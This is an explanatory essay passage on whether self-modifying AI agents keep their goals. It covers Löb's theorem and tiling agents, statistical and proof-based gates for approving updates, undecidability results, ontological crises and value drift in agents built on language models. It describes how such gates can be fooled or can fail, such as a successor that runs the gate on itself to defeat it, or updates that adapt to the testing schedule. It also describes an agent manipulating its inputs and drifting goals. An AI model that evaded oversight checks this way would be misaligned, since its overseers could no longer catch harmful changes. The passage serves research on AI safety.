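Starting with a much stronger system doesn't solve this. An agent could use a system that justifies trust in every system in the infinite series *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂, and so on. But its first successor must still use one system from the series, perhaps *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and each later successor must use a lower-numbered one until none remain.

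Under the Löbian obstacle, an agent that strictly follows its rule will eventually refuse every successor with a proof system like its own. It will stop improving, but its goals won't drift. The danger is that the agent or its designers will find the lack of improvement unacceptable and settle for a weaker check.

### Ways around the obstacle

Researchers have suggested several ways for a proof-based agent to keep approving successors, including two constructions in the tiling paper. According to Weaver, each construction gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. But this minimum doesn't ensure that each agent is as capable as the one before, so later agents may still be weaker than the first.

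James Payor suggests another approach in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), and notes that someone else proposed the same idea 13 years earlier. The agent proves that there will be a *proof* of safety when its successor acts, rather than proving that the successor will be safe. In the example, this means proving only line 1. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because line 1 is a claim about what the successor's code does. Payor expects the method to be brittle. It also leaves people outside the agent to decide whether proofs in *T* are reliable.

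*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* has the agent compare its successor with itself. A program *X* accepts a successor *Y* if ordinary arithmetic proves that *Y* can't lose in fewer steps than *X*. If *X* can't lose in one step, neither can *Y*. So *X* can't lose in two steps by handing over to *Y*, which means *Y* can't lose in two steps either, and so on. *X* accepts both itself and modified versions of itself as successors.

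"Can't lose sooner than" is transitive, so a long chain of such approvals also compares the last program with the first. A test of whether each successor is *close* to its predecessor doesn't do this. But the argument assumes at every step that what arithmetic proves is true, which people may reasonably believe but can't prove within arithmetic.

Designers could also prevent the agent from modifying its proof system. Weaver suggests that one solution could be to restrict which parts of its code a self-modifying machine may rewrite. Such a machine could improve how it searches for proofs but could not change its logic, and something would have to enforce the restriction.

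People who choose a proof system on the agent's behalf take a risk only once. Suppose they are 99 percent sure that *T* is reliable. If it is, no successor approved by a correct proof in *T* will fail because of *T*, however many successors there are. If each approval instead carried an independent risk, the total risk would grow with every successor.

A more radical option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the obstacle affects most of the logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents. These logics typically assume, for example, that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences about its knowledge, Löb's theorem turns this assumption into a proof of every sentence, including false ones. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Any logic that avoids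 it and still permits self-referential sentences must drop or weaken at least one of Löb's three conditions, so an agent might know something without knowing that it knows it.

Even a complete solution would not by itself preserve an agent's goals. *Embedded Agency* notes that results on Vingean reflection so far apply only to limited kinds of agents, such as satisficers. The paperclip maker with a target of 100 is a satisficer, so it could still approve a maximiser.

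### Trust without proof

An agent that assigns probabilities doesn't need certainty about its successor. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues built on this in 2025 with mathematical sketches of when such an agent would trust its later selves. By their definition, an agent trusts a later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

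Their results are for updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows this theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, so under most theories it should refuse. Before the toss, however, being an agent that would pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Most agents would therefore have a reason to rewrite themselves before the toss so that they would pay, but an updateless agent would not, because it would pay anyway.

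In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. For example, suppose a robot rewires itself on Monday so that it will bend wire on Tuesday. Another robot could pretend to do the rewiring and then bend the wire anyway. Both robots would behave the same outwardly and do equally well, so the first gains nothing by rewiring itself.

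Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. When one calculation settles everything in advance, the agent never has to trust its later self. A capable agent also can't plan its response to every situation, so it will have to do some of its thinking later.

They therefore turn to a version of the theory in which the agent makes one choice at a time. This agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it will press green the other time is less than one in three, red has the higher expected value, so it may settle for $5. It would do better to rewrite itself into an agent that plans both presses together.

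A second theorem assumes that the agent never faces such problems, which Demski and colleagues admit is close to assuming that it can trust itself. A third replaces this assumption with more detailed ones, including one they call Faith in Joint Argmax. Roughly, the agent must expect what it later chooses by maximising to be at least as good as the best choice it could fix now. A chess player can have this kind of faith in a program without knowing which move it will make.

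An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, points out that this is demanding, because the agent must know how good its future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. In the original theorem this takes logical omniscience, or knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. The note relaxes the assumption so that the agent's faith may fall short by up to ε. It then proves that, by the agent's own estimate, modifying itself is better than leaving itself alone by at most ε, because the steps of the proof don't magnify the error.

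This limit applies to a single decision. An agent that may rewrite itself for an illusory gain of ε is an ε-optimiser. If it also discounts the future, the later loss could still grow as Tětek and colleagues describe. The note, whose proofs are best treated as provisional, argues that a learning agent's errors will shrink to zero on average. But an average can approach zero while rare mistakes continue, and one irreversible modification may ruin the agent's goals.

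All these results concern whether an agent *wants* to change its later selves, which depends on what it expects them to do. If someone put the pill in Gandhi's tea without his knowledge, he could still trust his later self completely.

Another recent paper, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, requires only that an agent approximately trust its successor over a limited period, not full proof or a permanent guarantee. The agent can then only approach optimality as the period gets longer. This is a more realistic standard, but the agent in Tětek and colleagues' example would pass such a check for any period of up to 66 steps. To catch the failure, each successor would have to check the next one over a further period, as carefully as the first agent did.

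Nobody has shown that an agent would keep up its checks in this way. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when an AI system revises the mechanism that selects its successors, any guarantees for the old mechanism need checking again. It lists as an open question how such requirements could persist over long sequences of updates.

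## Can a test before every change protect the whole sequence?

An agent that can't verify its own successors could rely on an external gate to test each change. One advantage is that the gate's standards can stay the same when the agent changes. But even a gate that applies its standards without error can let the agent get steadily worse.

### Three accepted updates that halve a score

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. Suppose an agent has six tasks, and the gate gives it a point for each task it gets right within a time limit. The designers care about how many tasks it gets right, however long it takes. The gate can't always measure that, because the agent might never finish.

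The original agent gets all six tasks right but takes slightly too long over each one, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 6. Each of the first three updates makes it fast at one task and causes it to fail another.

| Version | Right and in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
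| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because each one raises the timed score by a point, even though it also lowers the true score by a point. The same construction works for any even number of tasks, and the true score always ends at half its original value.

The problem in this example is that the gate tests for a higher timed score, and the designers wanted something else. "Has a higher timed score than" is a transitive relation, so the three approvals together do prove that the last version has a higher timed score than the first. Unlike the tests in earlier examples, the gate doesn't allow small losses that add up. Nobody is trying to fool the gate, and none of the updates refers to the gate or to itself.

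The timed score sets a lower limit on the true score. An agent that gets three tasks right in time has a true score of at least 3, so the decline has to stop after three updates. A test that also gave points for wrong answers that looked right would not provide even this protection.

Moser and colleagues suggest testing each update with the short time limit and occasionally testing with a longer one. With a long enough limit, the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3, so the loss is obvious. But someone also has to run the long test on an earlier version. The last version has no slow answers left, so it scores 3 on both tests, which would look healthy to anyone who didn't know that the original scored 6. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast an agent could decline if its updates adapted to the testing schedule.

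Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, but anyone can check this result from the table.

### Why no automatic gate judges every update correctly

A better gate might try to judge the true score. The main theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem* is that no program can always reach a verdict, accept every genuine improvement, and accept nothing else. For any gate that always reaches a verdict, there is a possible successor that runs the gate on its own code, then fails its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a failure or rejects a successor that would have been an improvement.

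Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If a gate had at most a one-in-three chance of misjudging any update, a program could work out the gate's verdict for every possible sequence of tosses and follow the majority. That program would never be wrong, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome successor harder to write, but that successor is still a possible program. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

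The successor in the proof also needs enough time to run the gate. If the gate tests every candidate for up to 1,000 steps, running the gate takes more than 1,000 steps, so a candidate that tries to run it exceeds the time limit and scores nothing. A gate can therefore measure timed scores exactly, which brings back the problem with the six tasks.

Designers could instead give up the requirement to accept every improvement, as Schmidhuber did in 2003 with the Gödel machine, which makes only the rewrites it can prove are worthwhile. Moser and colleagues show that a test of this kind must miss infinitely many improvements. Proving that a successor improves on an agent that scores 0 requires proving that the agent scores 0. If it scores 0 because it runs forever, observing it will never confirm the score, and in infinitely many such cases the proof system contains no proof of the score either.

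### A small risk taken many times

Most gates rely on tests that can go wrong by chance. If a gate wrongly accepts 1 percent of unsafe updates and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of accepting at least one of 300 unsafe updates.

To keep the risk low over the agent's whole lifetime, the gate's error rate has to fall as the updates continue. Suppose the probability of accepting an unsafe update at step *n* is 0.03/*n*². However many steps there are, these probabilities add up to less than

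0.03 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.03 × π²/6 ≈ 0.049.

The probability of at least one mistake can't exceed this total, even if the mistakes are related. But the gate has to become extremely strict. It can accept at most one unsafe update in 33 at the first step, one in about 3,300 at the tenth, and one in 3 million at the 300th.

A stricter gate normally rejects more good updates too. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, another unreviewed preprint, studies this trade-off. In its main example, the gate gives each update a safety score. The scores of safe and unsafe updates both follow bell curves of the same width, but the average safe update scores one standard deviation higher. If the gate accepts a fraction δ of unsafe updates, the largest fraction of safe updates it can accept is

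Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1),

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With an error rate of 0.03/*n*², this gives:

| Step | Unsafe updates accepted | Safe updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 0.02% |

Even if every update the agent proposed were safe, the gate would accept an average of only about half an update in total, however long the sequence ran.

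### When do safety and progress conflict?

Scrivens proposes two conditions that a gate should meet over an endless sequence of updates. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe update at step *n*, and let TPRₙ, its true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts a safe one.

- Bounded risk: the sum of all the δₙ is finite.
- Unbounded progress: the sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite.

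A gate can meet the condition on risk by rejecting every change, or the condition on progress by accepting every change. The question is whether any gate can meet both.

Scrivens proves that a gate can't do so if its evidence leaves safe and unsafe updates mixed together and its error rate falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ, for some *p* greater than 1. "Mixed together" means that any range of evidence that safe updates sometimes produce is one that unsafe updates sometimes produce too. There must also be a limit on how strongly the evidence can favour safety, which Scrivens states as a finite Rényi divergence between the two distributions. Hölder's inequality then gives

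TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙᵝ,

where *C* is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. If δₙ is *c*/*n*ᵖ, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᵖᵝ, and its sum is finite when *p*β is greater than 1. For an error rate that falls with *n*², any β above one half is enough. With bell curves, β can be as close to 1 as we like, so the conflict arises for every *p* above 1.

It doesn't arise for every error rate, however. If δₙ is proportional to 1/(*n* ln² *n*), its sum is still finite, but δₙ falls slowly enough that the best gate for two bell curves can meet both conditions. Scrivens acknowledges this exception and calls the faster-falling rates the "practically relevant" ones. That is a weak reason to set the exception aside, because designers can choose how fast the error rate falls.

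A further theorem is more useful because it applies to any way of dividing a total risk *B* among *N* steps. For overlapping bell curves, dividing the risk equally works best. The expected number of safe updates the gate accepts is then at most *N* times the true positive rate at an error rate of *B*/*N*. If *B* is 1 and the curves are one standard deviation apart, the limit is about 9 safe updates in 100 steps, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. Scrivens compares the last figure with 500,000 for a gate that makes no errors and accepts half of all safe updates.

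A total risk of 1 is lenient, because if the update at every step were unsafe, the gate would have about a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one. With a total risk of 0.05, the same formula allows about 1.4 safe updates in 300 steps and 8 in a million steps. But Scrivens points out that for short sequences, a limited number of good updates may be all the designers need.

### A fence around the original

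Scrivens also describes a gate that meets both conditions. Suppose engineers have verified that a robot's original controller keeps it at least a distance *m* from every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios. Suppose they can also prove that changing the controller's parameters by a distance *d* moves the robot's path by at most *L* × *d*. The gate accepts a new controller only if its parameters are less than *m*/*L* from the original ones. The path then moves by less than *m*, so the robot can't hit any of the obstacles in those scenarios.

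In a demonstration with 240 parameters, *L* was 13.75 and the permitted distance was 0.0208. All 200 controllers that Scrivens sampled within that distance were safe, and the gate accepted about 29 percent of proposed changes.

Scrivens concludes that gates should verify updates instead of classifying them. But the impossibility theorem covers any rule that answers yes or no, including this gate. The gate avoids the impossibility result because there are no unsafe controllers within the permitted distance, so its evidence doesn't leave safe and unsafe updates mixed. Finding evidence that reliably marks out a safe region matters more than whether we call the gate a classifier or a verifier.

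The gate also meets the condition on progress, but this means rather little, because the condition counts accepted updates regardless of how much they improve the agent. The agent could keep changing forever within the gate's limit and never get much better. Because the gate measures distance from the original, it limits total improvement as well as total drift. For a language model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, Scrivens calculates that there is room for about two steps of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. To go further, engineers would have to verify a new starting point.

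For large models, the fence itself depends on an estimate. Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, an older language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the original level. All 50 random changes inside the fence were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. Scrivens estimated *L* by changing the parameters in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five to be cautious. A training method that searched for harmful directions might find one where the true value exceeded that estimate.

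### Spending a risk budget

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which keeps Schmidhuber's rule that a system should change only when it has a certificate of improvement. It uses statistical tests instead of proofs, because proofs about noisy learning systems are unattainable. The paper is a preprint that Wu and colleagues have since substantially revised.

The machine first screens each proposed update with a few quick trials. If the update looks promising, a confirmation test compares it with the current version on fresh evidence. The machine accepts the update only if the test would rarely give such a good result for an update that was no improvement.

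How rarely depends on how many confirmation tests there have been. The designers choose a lifetime risk δ, and the *k*th test may use

αₖ = δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the terms cancel in pairs and the series sums to δ. With a budget of 5 percent, the first test may use 2.5 percent, the second about 0.83 percent, and the tenth about 0.045 percent. Updates that fail the screening use none of the budget.

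The probability that the machine ever accepts an update that fails to improve the score is then at most δ. If δ is 0.05 and the score itself never changes, there is at least a 95 percent chance that each version scores higher than the one before, and so that the last version scores higher than the first.

Wu and colleagues tested the machine in 2,000 simulated runs in which it adjusted a program that calculates integrals. When they accepted every update that passed screening, 76.5 percent of the runs adopted at least one harmful change. With the full procedure, none did, and the average final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but the procedure needed about nine times as many evaluations. Confirming each update at a flat 5 percent level, with no lifetime budget, also led to no harmful changes and needed slightly fewer evaluations. In this experiment, the benefit came from the confirmation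 tests, and the shrinking budget added no measurable benefit.

The budget did reduce errors in a second set of simulations, each with 40 rounds of helpful, useless and harmful updates. With flat 5 percent tests, between 3.4 and 4.0 percent of runs accepted at least one update that wasn't an improvement. With the budget, this fell to 0.2 percent or less. But nearly all the errors it prevented involved useless updates rather than harmful ones, and the machine missed many helpful updates. When the larger of the two possible improvements was 0.10 on the simulation's scale, the machine accepted an average of 0.3 helpful updates per run with the budget, compared with 1.3 with the flat tests.

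These misses occurred partly because each test was limited to 512 observations. The confirmation test had a 28.7 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.10 at the 5 percent level, but only a 4.6 percent chance at the level the budget allows for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues calculate that even the best possible test with 512 observations could not exceed 14.6 percent at that level. They also prove that, in simulations of this kind, a machine with a fixed limit on evidence will almost certainly accept only finitely many updates, even if it runs forever. Scrivens found the same conflict between safety and progress.

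A modest amount of extra evidence can ease the conflict. One of the tests that Wu and colleagues describe uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. If each observation is between −1 and 1, the average improvement is *g* and the permitted risk is α, an update passes this test once the number of observations exceeds 2 ln(1/α)/*g*². For an average improvement of 0.1, that means about 740 observations at the first test, 1,540 at the tenth and 6,100 at the millionth. The number grows slowly, even as the permitted risk falls almost to zero, because it depends on the logarithm of that risk.

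So a gate can remain strict over a very long sequence without blocking all progress, if the uncertainty comes from random noise. But more observations can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Repeating the timed test of the six tasks a million times would only increase the statistical confidence with which the gate classified each harmful update as an improvement.

Wu and colleagues also ran a short trial of the machine on real learning. They trained an image classifier and had the machine choose between versions trained further at different learning rates, which control how much each training example changes a model. The first update raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4 to 77.4 percent, and the machine accepted it. The second had appeared 0.43 percentage points better in development. In the confirmation test, only the updated version was right on 401 draws and only its predecessor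 was right on 405, so the machine rejected the update. A flat 5 percent test would also have rejected it. Wu and colleagues say that one run with two decisions can't show how often the machine would make mistakes over a long sequence.

Earlier claims need more caution. The first version of the paper reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset. The revision attributes that figure to a different baseline comparison and reports a gain of 1.5 points in a matched comparison. It also stops counting two other reported improvements as certified, because the published bounds didn't support them.

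Even when the statistics are right, the guarantee covers only the score the machine tests. Wu and colleagues say that it can't fix a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or an evaluator that has changed. It puts no limit on rare catastrophic losses, so an update could raise the average score and still add a small chance of disaster. If the agent's tasks change, the designers need a new argument that the tests are valid. The guarantee also doesn't ensure progress. Unlike Schmidhuber's theorem, it doesn't establish that a rewrite is the best choice for the agent's whole future.

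The guarantee therefore covers goals only to the extent that the score measures them. A paperclip maker that had begun to care about staples would still pass every test if it made more paperclips under test conditions.

### Is lasting safety undecidable?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, argues more broadly that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. If so, designers could certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour had stopped changing.

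The argument applies a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever prints the word "paperclip".

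Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule for updating programs and asks which programs keep their safety status, meaning that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. If the result of an update depends only on what the program does, then whether the program keeps its status also depends only on what it does. The paper assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces output is unsafe before and after its update. Some programs therefore keep their status and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always tell which.

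This proof is sound, but it doesn't establish the claim about systems *already known* to be safe. To decide whether an update changes a program's status, an algorithm may have to find out whether the program was safe before the update, and that could be the only difficult part. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update deletes every output except the one for input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "it will become unsafe" is right about every program known to be safe.

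The claim does hold for some other update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers question 0 correctly, and the update makes it finish question 1 before giving that answer. A program that answers question 0 correctly but never finishes question 1 is safe before the update and unsafe after it. No algorithm can tell, for every safe program, whether it will finish question 1. The safety certificate helps little because it covers only question 0, while the update makes safety also depend on how the program handles question 1.

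The same paper shows how a series of tests can fail. Suppose engineers test version *t* of a program on inputs 0 to *t*. Version *t* could get exactly those inputs right and all later ones wrong. Every version would then pass all its tests and still fail on infinitely many inputs. This problem applies to tests that only observe a program's behaviour. Engineers can sometimes read the code as well, and a short proof about the code can cover every input.

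Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI supervisor would be as hard to certify as the system it supervises, because it must be just as general to understand a general system. But the supervisor doesn't have to predict everything the system could do. It could require a proof with every update and check it with a small, fixed program. This test would reject some good updates, as the Gödel machine does, but the program wouldn't need a more powerful supervisor to check it.

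A property that no algorithm can decide for all programs can still be proved for some of them. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but a program that counts down from ten and then stops clearly will. Designers need to choose a system and a set of permitted updates whose safety they can prove, and reject all other updates. They don't need a gate that can judge every program.

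Suppose a paperclip factory is safe as long as it never runs more than ten machines at once. Its planning software passes all its orders through a filter that blocks any order that would start an eleventh machine. Updates may rewrite the planner in any way but can't alter or bypass the filter. Every later version of the software is therefore safe by this standard, even if the planner never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply to the factory because no permitted update can turn a safe program into an unsafe one.

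According to the paper, its results don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and designers can avoid the obstacle by restricting either the updates or the property they want to certify. The paper describes such restrictions as a loss of generality. In the factory, the loss is small because the planner can still be any program. This case is easy because the filter can check each order by counting machines. A filter for "still has its original goals" would be much harder to write, because a single order rarely shows what the planner is trying to achieve.

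## Can learning change what an agent's goals mean?

Even if engineers managed to write a filter that blocked every edit to an agent's goals, the goals could still change, because they refer to things in the world and the agent uses its beliefs to identify those things. An agent that makes paperclips needs some idea of what a paperclip is. If it learns something that alters this idea, it may start to pursue different outcomes, even though nobody edited its goals and it never chose to change them.

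### Ontological crises

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. It can't rank its plans until it has translated its goal into the new terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

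People have such crises too. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Aims that came from the religion may suddenly seem obsolete or meaningless, and the person has to rebuild their preferences to fit a new worldview.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining an agent's goal over its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. The utility functions in Everitt and colleagues' theorem are of this kind because they assign numbers to histories of actions and percepts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want an agent to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy that it may learn to manipulate.

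### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal automatically, and he tests the idea on a very small world. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The translation uses a map φ that gives, for each state in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The value of a new state *s* is the average value of the old states *o* that it might correspond to:

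*U*_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*_old(*o*).

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one. Together, the two maps let the agent use either model to make the other's predictions. To predict a step to the right in the five-cell corridor, for example, the agent can convert its position to the four-cell model, predict the step there and convert the result back. A program adjusts both maps to make such predictions as accurate as possible for every move and observation.

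The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, the goal of standing in the second of the four old cells.

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

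The original goal does not change, because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor. The cells between the ends look alike, so the agent can tell them apart only by counting steps. An agent that wanted to be in old cell 2 will now count being in the new middle cell as half a success.

Even the first goal can be translated in more than one way. De Blanc allows that, on a slightly strained reading, the agent might instead stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same cell, so the agent never had to decide which it wanted.

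A more detailed model can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent values positions 0 to 9 on a line by their number, then learns that each position is really ten smaller ones, numbered 0 to 99 in total. If it gives each small position the value of the old one that contains it, positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, and it has no reason to go beyond 90. If it instead values each small position at its new number divided by ten, it will go on to 99. The old goal provides no basis for choosing between these translations, because it was defined only over the ten original positions.

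Repeated translation can also blur a goal. Suppose the agent that wanted old cell 2 returns to the four-cell model and translates its already translated goal back. Under de Blanc's maps, cell 2 is now worth 0.85 and cell 3 is worth 0.14. After five round trips the values are about 0.57 and 0.40, even though each translation was the best the program had found. The goal of standing at the right end loses nothing in the same five trips. The agent could avoid the blurring by keeping a record of its first goal and always translating from that.

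De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for a simple class of models and takes too much computation for large models. The program also found several different maps that no small adjustment could improve, so another run might have given the agent a different goal.

### The diamond maximiser

Even a goal that seems exactly defined can run into this problem. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, poses the puzzle of how to write a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible if it had an enormous computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The puzzle leaves out the difficulty of describing complicated human values to show what other difficulties remain.

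LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes a case in which the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their AI can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms and carbon is object type 6. Its utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. The AI then sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, which none of its hypotheses directly describes. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the AI the results.

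The AI would then try to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and would give no value to the carbon around it. Its utility function would still be the one its designers wrote. An agent can therefore preserve its utility function, as the argument for goal preservation predicts, and still stop doing what it was built to do.

A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would count those structures instead. LessWrong calls this utility rebinding and treats it as an open problem. It is difficult partly because it can require new decisions about what to value. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a concept of carbon from before anyone knew of neutrons doesn't settle whether it qualifies as carbon. Arbital's definition includes it by allowing any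 number of neutrons, but only because its author already knew about them.

The same article compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still have to decide how much to care about it. Once we describe people in terms of mental abilities, we have to decide which of those abilities matter, and the old category of "person" didn't specify which.

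This is a problem for detecting drift by comparing an agent with an imaginary one that has the same knowledge but the original final goals. If the original goal didn't determine whether carbon-14 counts, there are two such imaginary agents, one that counts it and one that doesn't. The real agent will differ from at least one of them whatever it does.

An agent would probably face these choices long before it discovered new physics. It might think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would have to rebind its goal whenever it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

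One possible solution is to write the goal as a description that the agent can look for in any model it learns. Hibbard proposed something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions*, where the designers first write the utility function as specifications to match against structures in the learned model. One suggestion on LessWrong for identifying diamond is to search for things that contain six each of three smaller things and are bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent could repeat this search whenever its model changes. But an atom with six electrons, six protons and six neutrons is carbon-12, so the description excludes carbon-14.

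The agent could also ask its programmers about unclear cases. But it would first need to find its programmers in the new model, and it may have learned to recognise them as things made of indivisible atoms.

### Which concepts are sure to translate?

Some concepts should survive a change of model better than others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be certain that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. The paper applies this result to two agents, but the result could equally describe one agent before and after it learns something.

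Their main example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to an even temperature throughout. Take two well-separated portions of the gas. Temperature meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the temperature, the details of one portion give no further information about the details of the other.
- Redundancy: either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Suppose a second model makes the same predictions about both portions, and its own hidden quantities fully explain what the portions have in common. Those quantities must then determine the temperature, because one can work out the temperature from either portion alone, which makes it part of what they have in common.

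Wentworth and Lorell also prove that a concept must meet both conditions to have this guarantee. The second model might use the exact state of one portion as its hidden quantity. If that portion alone doesn't reveal the concept, nobody could recover the concept from that model. The bias of a die therefore lacks the guarantee when the observations are two rolls. The rolls are independent once we know the bias, but one roll is far too little to reveal it.

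So de Blanc's agent may be able to keep its temperature goal after it gives up classical physics. The two theories would have to agree about the gas but could disagree about other things. The theorem also tolerates small errors in the conditions, but it shows only that a translation exists, and the agent still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that suitable concepts don't always exist, and it is much less clear that personhood or happiness would qualify than that temperature would.

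### Many goals in one network

The agents discussed so far each have one written goal. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, considers AI agents built on language models, which have many loosely defined goals and no separate utility function. He expects developers to give these agents lasting memories because learning on the job makes them more useful.

Most of what such an agent remembers, like where to file a report, only helps it pursue the goals it has. But suppose it values being helpful, harmless and honest towards people, and it concludes that some animals or AI systems are people too. If it stores that belief, the same values will lead to very different behaviour. Herd compares this to a child who becomes vegetarian after realising that meat comes from killing animals. The child may have cared about animals all along, in which case only a belief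 has changed. In a neural network, it may be impossible to separate a change in belief from a change in values.

Learning can also alter the balance between goals. Herd accepts that a capable agent with a single coherent goal has a reason to protect it, but an agent with many goals has no single standard for judging a small shift among them. If honesty gains a little influence at the expense of kindness, the change is an improvement by the standard of honesty and a loss by the standard of kindness. An agent with exact weights for its goals could combine them into one utility function and protect that, but a learned network may weigh its goals differently in every context.

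A simple model shows how far the balance could move. Suppose an agent's honesty and kindness start with equal influence. Whenever they conflict, each wins with a probability equal to its current share of influence, and the winner gains influence. An urn that starts with one white and one black ball can represent this. At each conflict, we draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour.

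Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The share of white balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. In half of all such agents, one value will end up with more than three quarters of the influence. After 100 conflicts, the next one changes the shares by less than a percentage point, so the agent looks stable even if it is far from where it began. The process has no bias towards either value, so nobody could have predicted at the start which one would gain more influence.

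Herd suggests that an agent might go through something like this when it reflects on its own values. In this process, which he calls "value crystallization", the values become more coherent and perhaps eventually reflectively stable. The result might depend heavily on the path the agent happened to take, or engineers might be able to predict it if they understood the starting state well enough. He is also unsure whether it would be good or bad.

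People provide some evidence that a mind with many goals needn't drift far from them. Many people who lose their religion still want to help others, and change only their view of how to do it. But a human life is short, and people can't copy themselves or rewrite their own brains.

### Can an agent prepare for what it doesn't yet understand?

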